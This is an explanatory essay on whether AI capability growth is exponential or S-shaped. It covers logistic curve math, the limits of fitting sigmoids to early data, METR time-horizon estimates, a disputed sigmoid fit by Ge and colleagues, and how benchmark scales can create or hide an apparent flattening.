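# Early, late or no S-curve: what diminishing returns, historical precedent and practical limits can tell about AI progress

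## What an S-curve is and what the three tests ask

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling that it approaches but does not pass. Epidemics are the standard example. Cases multiply while most people are still healthy, and the rise slows once few people remain to infect. S-curves matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence because their early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth, which has no ceiling. Several measures of AI ability have climbed steeply since about 2019. The climb may be the early part of an S-curve, it may be about to flatten, or it may not flatten in the years that matter for present decisions. People who argue over these possibilities rely on three informal tests: whether returns to effort are diminishing, how earlier technologies and earlier predictions about AI turned out, and whether a practical limit is near.

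### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. With y for the quantity and t for time, the equation is

dy/dt = r·y

where dy/dt is the speed at which y rises and r is the growth rate. Since the speed is proportional to y itself, doubling takes the same time at every size, about 0.69 divided by r. At r = 0.69 per year the quantity doubles every year and grows about a thousandfold in ten.

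In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who wanted to model populations with limited resources, added one factor:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling, y/K is the share of it that the quantity has reached, and the damping term, 1 − y/K, is the share still left. While y is much smaller than K, the damping term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to almost nothing. The result is the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve.

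| Share of the ceiling reached | Percentage growth, relative to r | Absolute gain per unit of time, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

On a logistic curve, percentage growth falls from the start, but absolute gains keep rising until y reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point. Yearly gains are largest there, although percentage growth has already halved. When y is at a tenth of the ceiling, percentage growth is only a tenth lower than on a pure exponential. Scatter in the data easily hides such a small difference, so early data cannot determine the ceiling. Other S-curves have different inflection points; for the Gompertz curve, a common alternative, it is at about 37% of the ceiling.

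### Three stand-ins for y

"AI ability" has no natural unit, so any claim about its curve depends on a choice of measure. Three measures recur in the debate.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It describes the difficulty of a task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long a system can work alone. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the 95% confidence interval on the second figure ran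 from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score for comparing models over time. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The lower the probability the model gave to the actual next piece, the larger the penalty, and the loss is the average penalty. Lower loss is better, so this curve falls towards a floor instead of rising towards a ceiling.

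Critics dispute what such numbers mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that the charts greatly overstate what AI achieves in real research work. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update shows some capabilities still improving exponentially, with models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

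### Early, late and absent

A trend is early on its S-curve when it is well before the inflection point, and late when it is near or past it. The S-curve is absent when the trend doesn't flatten within the period and range being considered. So if the inflection point is forty years away, the trend is early on its S-curve over the long term, but the S-curve is absent for someone planning the next five years.

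Nobody in this debate argues for unlimited growth. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attacks people who expect AI to flatten soon, but grants that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who often describes AI progress as exponential, once added an asterisk saying he technically meant logistic. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes him and calls this a large concession, because a logistic curve slows down and tops out. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has forecast a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, accepts that individual technologies level off. His long-running opponent, Theodore Modis, is a forecaster who has fitted logistic curves to a vast range of data. Kurzweil holds that they disagree only about how long the levelling takes, according to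 *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025).

The dispute is over when growth flattens and at what level, and people often merge the two questions. A trend can be close to its ceiling whether that ceiling lies above or below the abilities people care about. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at 12 hours. The ceiling is then 24 hours, or three working days, and a system will never have even odds of finishing a project that takes a skilled person a month. If the inflection point is instead at 1,000 hours, the ceiling is 2,000 hours, about a working year. When the trend reaches 1,000 hours, it is late by definition and whoever predicted flattening was right, but AI systems already complete half of the projects that would take a person six months. Progress can also end above the human level, as it would in chess if the best programs, which play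 far better than any human ever has, stopped improving tomorrow. And a trend can be early, and rising at nearly full speed, on a curve whose ceiling is too low to matter.

### Successive S-curves

Progress from one method can level off while the field keeps advancing, because another method takes over. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with the airspeed record. Three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each improved, reached their limits and gave way to the next. The series ended at about 3,500 km/h, when no government or company had enough reason to pay for a successor. Kurzweil generalises this succession of methods into what he calls a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before, which together trace an exponential.

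Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the idea to language models. They split ability into two components, the base model and reasoning. The base model improved as developers made it larger and trained it on more data. Reasoning is the skill of working through a problem step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In their account, overall ability is the product of the two components.

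Multiplying the curves matters because percentage growth rates add up when quantities multiply. A logistic curve grows at a rate of nearly r while it is far below its ceiling and nearly zero once it is close. The product of several such curves therefore grows at roughly r times the number of curves that have yet to flatten. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced curves, where growth is exponential at first, slows as each component flattens, and stops after the last one does. Keeping percentage growth steady then requires a new method to replace each one that runs out.

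A flattening in one method is weak evidence about AI progress as a whole unless we also know something about the supply of new methods. Fisher and Severini describe a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates; if innovations keep pace, it holds steady; and if innovations come faster, it speeds up. Ge and colleagues see the open question as whether anyone will find another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which they leave to people who know the field.

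### The three tests

Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each of the three tests has a version that supports a plateau and a version that supports continued growth, so either camp can use it.

According to the argument from **diminishing returns**, the trend is near or past its inflection point and will soon flatten, because each further increase in computing power, money or researchers brings a smaller improvement than the last.

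Economists often reason this way. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini say this implies that AI progress may soon slow. An older analysis from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from AI in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs only from about 65% to about 75%.

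In the opposing argument, returns also diminish, but AI can take over AI research, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next and growth continues or accelerates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

The argument from historical precedent is that AI will probably level off because earlier technologies that grew this fast did, and that forecasts that it won't level off deserve little trust because earlier confident forecasts about AI failed.

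Modis argues from precedent that growth levels off, because everything under competitive pressure meets natural limits. Kurzweil uses the long record of computer hardware to argue the opposite. Astral Codex Ten cites past predictions of flattening that failed, such as those of official forecasters who expected the growth of solar power to level out year after year, when it did not.

The same post also uses the trend's age as a precedent. Someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of running for at least t more. AI scaling has run for seven years, so the chance of at least two more is 7/9, and the chance of an earlier end is about 22%.

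The **practical limits** test starts from the premise that progress depends on something that will run out, such as training data, electricity or funding, or on a method that cannot pass a certain point. The conclusion is that growth flattens when the trend reaches that limit.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, proposes a limit of the second kind. He argues that where good information about the desired outcome is lacking, AI learns from how humans act and so will not outperform them. In the contrary version, no limit slows progress within the period at issue, so there is no S-curve in that period. Astral Codex Ten attributes this view to forecasters who model AI growth in detail and think developers can keep expanding at the present rate for another few years.

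These inferences address more than one question. Diminishing returns are evidence about where the trend is on its curve, but they don't show how high the ceiling is. Acemoglu's argument is about the ceiling's height, and even if it is correct, we still don't know how soon AI will reach that ceiling.

### An example of both futures held open

Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, draws on all three tests and does not pick a side. Carlini, a computer security researcher, published the essay a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if they were only cheaper and somewhat better in five years. He thought an outcome between these two was more likely than either.

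As evidence of a plateau, he pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which in his reading performed only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. Perhaps developers would now pay ten times as much for each small improvement. His precedent was NASA, whose share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered, though an observer in the 1960s could have extrapolated from its growth to bases on the moon.

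He also had precedents for continued growth. Better computers help engineers design better computers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just built its reasoning model r1 by having an earlier model attempt hard problems and training that model on its successful attempts.

He publicly changed his mind about limits. Physical laws explain why neither a tall tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the moon. He knew of no such law for language models, only of limits that people, including him, had proposed and models had then passed. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth, but admitted that he had no idea what. He also wondered whether doubters like himself now had the burden of proof, after a trend had held across six orders of magnitude.

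Carlini said he would become much more sceptical of the fast future if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. If a plateau was coming, he expected more releases like GPT-4.5 and expected investors to stop paying for them.

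## Finding the turning point by fitting a curve to past data

While growth is still steep, forecasters can seldom predict where it will level off by fitting a logistic curve to the measurements so far. If they could, they would have little need of the three tests.

### What early measurements can reveal

Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve that doubles every 4 months at the start and has a ceiling of 100 hours. Later, the doubling time at the current rate is 4 months divided by the damping term. At 5 hours the damping term is 0.95, so the doubling time is still only 4.2 months. At 50 hours, the inflection point, it is 8 months. The last column of the table follows a pure exponential that starts the same way and never slows.

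| Time horizon on the logistic curve | Doubling time at that moment | Time horizon on the exponential at the same date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.2 months | 5.3 hours |
| 10 hours | 4.4 months | 11 hours |
| 25 hours | 5.3 months | 33 hours |
| 50 hours | 8 months | 100 hours |
| 80 hours | 20 months | 400 hours |

When the logistic curve reaches a time horizon of 5 hours, the exponential is only 16 minutes higher. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. A 16-minute gap is too small to detect with that much uncertainty, even though the inflection point is by then only 17 months away.

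Constance Crozier showed in 2020 that the method fails even on data generated from an S-curve. Crozier picked an S-curve at random, generated points from it with random errors added, and refitted an S-curve each time more points became available. The fitted curve was badly wrong during the steep early growth and still wrong in the middle stretch, where growth is close to a straight line, even with more than 40 points. It matched the true curve only once the points had begun to level off.

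Sigmoid fits also tend to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found that the fits typically put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date moved later with each new forecast until the real one arrived. Forecasters made the same error with Covid-19. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that the pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

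### Damping that leaves no trace

If noise were the only obstacle, better measurement would remove it. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfect measurements would fix it exactly. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, raises a deeper problem in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*: nobody knows that the curve is logistic. The general equation for an S-curve is

dy/dt = r·y·H(y)

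where H(y) is the damping term. It starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling, but it can fall in any number of ways. The logistic curve assumes a straight line, H(y) = 1 − y/K.

In an epidemic, a straight-line damping term would be correct if everyone had the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and met them equally often. Once half the population was infected, half the friends an infected person met would already be infected, and the growth rate would be half what it was at the start. But real friends tend to know each other, and people stay at home when they hear of an outbreak, so the true damping term may fall faster or slower than the straight line at first, or stay at 1 until late and then drop.

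In the last case, no fit can locate the ceiling before growth starts to slow. Sandberg and colleagues work through a damping term that stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero, so growth is purely exponential up to the halfway point. If the time horizon behaved like this, ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours would produce identical data until the horizon reached 50 hours, and even an infinite number of error-free measurements would not be enough to distinguish them. A shortage of electricity could work this way if it slowed nothing until developers wanted more power than they could get.

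A hidden group can have the same effect. In another of their simulations, a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and in how long people carry the disease before they can pass it on. Two epidemics with different values for these traits match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. New products pose a similar problem because the first buyers are enthusiasts, and their purchases may be no guide to what everyone else will do.

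The solution is to use information beyond the data being fitted. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, so the curve's ceiling can be no higher than the population. Armstrong suggests extending the exponential to a known ceiling and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind the exponential.

Sandberg and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the growth rate in advance. They took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. An estimate made without any data would therefore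 have averaged 1, the correct answer.

For real forecasts, they advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early. The time horizon has no equivalent of a population count to cap it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of METR's original time-horizon paper, notes that a future system could technically have an infinite time horizon.

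### METR's exponential

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, and timed skilled people on most of the same tasks. They then fitted an exponential curve to the models' time horizons by release date, using a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. The time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025.

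They considered more elaborate curves but rejected them. The exponential has only two adjustable numbers and already accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms, so with 12 models a more flexible curve would probably have fitted the noise. They wrote of a logistic curve that, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

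A logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling can match any exponential over the range of the data, so it never has to fit worse. METR's website is therefore not quite right to call a logistic curve a poor fit on the grounds that growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. METR's other reason is sound. When only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

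The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks and years are included. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the length of the rest. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, the same as METR had found with the old tasks after adding newer models, but recent growth looked faster.

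| Period fitted | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for recent years changed because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

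Outside reanalyses have found METR's estimate of the growth rate much more robust than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, including tasks that some people attempted and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too. Fithian and Drew Nguyen also revised the horizons but did not dispute the exponential growth. An S-curve's ceiling is itself a time horizon, so a ceiling estimated from these data would be subject to the same error even if an S-curve were the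 right curve to fit.

### A sigmoid through the same measurements

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

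That date implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, and the curve would have been at half its ceiling between the two. The highest horizon in their data was already 173 minutes. The fit put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling not far above the latest measurement, which are the features Sandberg and colleagues warn about.

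The main evidence for the sigmoid was its close fit to the data. Its mean squared error was 27.37 minutes squared, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, so the sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But the comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons that have little to do with whether growth is slowing.

METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. If errors are measured in minutes instead, doubling GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is an error of a thirtieth of a minute, while doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is an error of 173 minutes, which counts about 27 million times as much once squared. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line.

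Ge and colleagues also chose the sigmoid that minimized this score, then compared it with an exponential that METR had chosen by a different rule. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. The score is also in-sample, meaning that each curve is judged on the same models used to fit it, which favors a flexible curve whether or not it predicts anything. A fair comparison would fit both curves by the same rule and test them on models left out of the fit.

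### Two sigmoids multiplied

Ge and colleagues also fitted the two-part account of progress described earlier, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the base model. Written out, it is

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, B and R are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, R is zero. They then tried the same formula with exponentials in place of the two logistic curves, and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces.

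| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes squared) |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Two-part model with splines | 511.80 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 |

The scores in the table reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve, as the bottom row shows. The two-part model with exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's when its reasoning term is set close to zero, so under the same fitting rule it could hardly do worse than METR's curve. Yet its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, but the single sigmoid to the horizons in minutes.

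The two-part model put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. So although both S-shaped models were fitted to the same data, growth was already slowing in 2025 under the single sigmoid, but would not slow relative to METR's trend until mid-2026 under the two-part model.

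Their theorem concerns a simplified version, a product of k logistic curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α, which must be at least 2, is the spacing between inflection points. Before time zero, f grows like e^(kx). Between time zero and the last inflection point it is approximately

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

and after that it stays between a quarter and 1. In the middle stretch the percentage growth rate works out at about k − x/α, so it falls steadily from k to zero.

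The theorem fits METR's data less well than Ge and colleagues suggest. In the theorem, all k curves grow from the beginning, so percentage growth is fastest at the start and can never increase. But METR's doubling times got shorter after 2024. Unlike the theorem, the fitted model can account for this, because reasoning contributes nothing until it is introduced and then adds its own growth.

Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They say the scores are not strictly comparable, their models have more adjustable numbers, the multiplication needs much more testing, and two components leave out a good deal. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal consideration. But they overstate METR's position. They say METR found that the inflection point lies far in the future, while METR's paper says that nobody can predict it.

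The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has a more assertive title. The preprint was titled *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and offered "a competing hypothesis"; the new title is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and still says the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast. It now also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

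### The models that came next

When the preprint appeared, one model's estimated horizon had already passed the single sigmoid's ceiling. METR had published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models in the fit, on 19 December 2025. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, but the 95% interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so measurement error could still have explained the result.

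That defence failed within two weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval from 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Cotra afterwards used a figure of about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. The newer estimates come from the enlarged set of tasks, which had raised the horizons of recent models by up to 55%. Raising the fitted ceiling by 55% would bring it to about 5.2 hours, still below the 5.3-hour lower bound.

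METR then evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Astral Codex Ten put the preprint first in a list of cases where forecasters had announced a flattening too early.

METR's exponential also predicted poorly. Starting from GPT-2's 2 seconds and doubling every 207 days, it reaches only a little over three hours by March 2026, a fifth of the figure for Mythos Preview. The two-part model, which closely matched METR's exponential until July, underestimated growth as well.

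The two-part model's later prediction, an inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, is harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described fast progress that November. But absolute gains are largest around an inflection point, so fast progress five months later does not by itself contradict the model, although a doubling time that kept shortening would.

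These results rule out a ceiling of about three hours, but they don't establish that growth is exponential. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours could fit the same measurements.

### Judging curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) comes closer to the fair comparison that the dispute lacked. It compared eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and scored its predictions for the following months, then repeated the process, adding one observation at a time, until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the prediction error over six months.

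On three of the four measures, progress from 2023 onwards clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this amounts to a switch from one exponential to a steeper one, because a straight line in the logarithm means exponential growth. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

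WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

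None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, so this did not directly test the Ge model. Five could only accelerate, and a sixth was a straight line. The other two, the pair of lines and a line with one possible bend, could show slower growth in the later period, so a marked slowdown before April 2026 might have appeared in them. The pair of lines instead showed faster growth in the later period.

### How late a fit detects a turn

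Curve fitting did find an upward turn in AI progress, but only well after it had happened. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues noticed that the time horizon seemed to have grown faster since 2024, but with seven leading models from that period, they could not say whether this was more than noise. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, estimated that the ECI began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either the dating is imprecise or something besides reasoning contributed.

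The next turn took about a year to confirm. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

An explanation of why growth changed speed can support a forecast that the curve alone cannot. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the Time Horizon 1.1 figures, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could expand reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget.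 Once it took up a sizable part, that source of extra speed would run out.

A downward turn would be no easier to detect. On the example curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, the time horizon at the inflection point is half what the exponential would give, and a single estimate can be off by that much. The time horizon falls to a third of the exponential's value four months later and a fifth after eight months. Errors that affect all models alike matter less for the trend, so several models in a row below the exponential could confirm a turn sooner than the interval for any one of them suggests. But that requires tasks long enough to measure the models, and in May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. At 16 hours, growth on the example curve has slowed only slightly, to a doubling time of 4.8 months.

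## How the choice of measure creates or hides a flattening

People who disagree about whether AI progress is slowing are often looking at the same progress on different vertical axes. The same steady improvement can look like an S-curve, a straight line or an exponential, depending on the scale.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which has to flatten near 100% however much the model's ability grows. Suppose each new model multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7, where p is the chance of success. Ability measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, then rises by 1 with each model. Suppose also that every task on the test takes a skilled person one hour, and that each new model multiplies the time horizon by about 2.7 as well.

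| Ability (log-odds) | Score on the test | Gain over the previous model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | | 3 minutes |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points | 8 minutes |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points | 22 minutes |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 1 hour |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 20 hours |

The scores rise faster and faster until 50%, then more slowly through 73%, 88% and 95%, even though the time horizon of the same models grows exponentially throughout. The inflection point at 50% comes from the test, and it would occur two or three models later on a test of ten-hour tasks.

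*Large language models are not improving exponentially* finds evidence of a slowdown in four percentage charts that Mollick had shared. The post is right that an exponential cannot describe a percentage for long. Mollick's curve for GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI work with that of human professionals, stood at 87% in early March 2026 and was due to pass 100% in late April. But the post also treats shrinking percentage-point gains as a sign that ability is improving more slowly. It cites the GDPval score, which rose by only 12 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to 83%, its smallest gain up to then. Those 12 points doubled the odds of success, from about 2.4:1 to 4.9:1. A model starting at 41% would have to gain 17 points to double its odds.

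A metric can be meaningful even if its 100% ceiling is not, contrary to what the post argues. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares benchmarks to thermometers, which work only within a range. A mercury thermometer, for example, fails once the mercury freezes.

Log-odds are not a neutral scale either. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, so log-odds also flatten as models approach that score. Which part of the scale matters also depends on the use. For an autopilot, as Lewis points out, almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, while for scientific breakthroughs any success rate above zero could be transformative.

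### Distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, and the ECI joins old and new on one scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve that produced the scores in the table above. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

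The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no ceiling, but the distances between its scores depend on the choice of σ, the S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its benchmark score. Under the formula, a rise from 27% to 50% on any given benchmark is the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves can fit the benchmark scores equally well and would give different distances. The zero point and the size of a unit are also conventions; Epoch AI once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. Percentage growth in the ECI therefore has no meaning, and a straight line on it is not evidence against exponential progress.

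Lewis worries more about which benchmarks go into the index. Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks' average α is about 1.5 times that of the older ones. Lewis suspects that they tilted the index towards reasoning models and so produced at least part of the 2024 speed-up, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up. This fits Lewis's account, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and adding others to an index does not affect it. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained for WeirdML's conditions.

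### Time horizons and the longest task

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit. METR estimates it with nearly the same formula as the ECI:

chance of success = σ(α · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, equal steps in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes. Plain scores follow a roughly straight line until 2024 and a steeper one since, while the same results plotted in hours form the well-known exponential.

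He argues that hours are a poor measure of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that release would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder relative to their skill, so steady gains in a model's ability look exponential when measured in human time.

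The time people need for a task is also an uneven guide to how hard AI finds it. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost in proportion elsewhere. If a line of models improved at a constant rate, its horizon would therefore grow quickly through that range and then more slowly. This may explain some of the fast growth up to a 30-minute horizon, but not why the horizon kept doubling every few months afterwards.

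A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but a test set can run out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 set as nearly saturated, weeks after its release. Once a model completes almost every task, the estimate of its horizon depends on a few failures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly saturated the tasks, and the testers could place its horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

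Passing more tasks can even lower a model's estimated time horizon. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes reduces its estimated horizon by about 25%. The fitted curve then drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. When a benchmark is saturated, percentage scores always look flat, but time horizon estimates become erratic and can hide a real flattening as easily as they can suggest a false one.

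### Whether general capability has a unit

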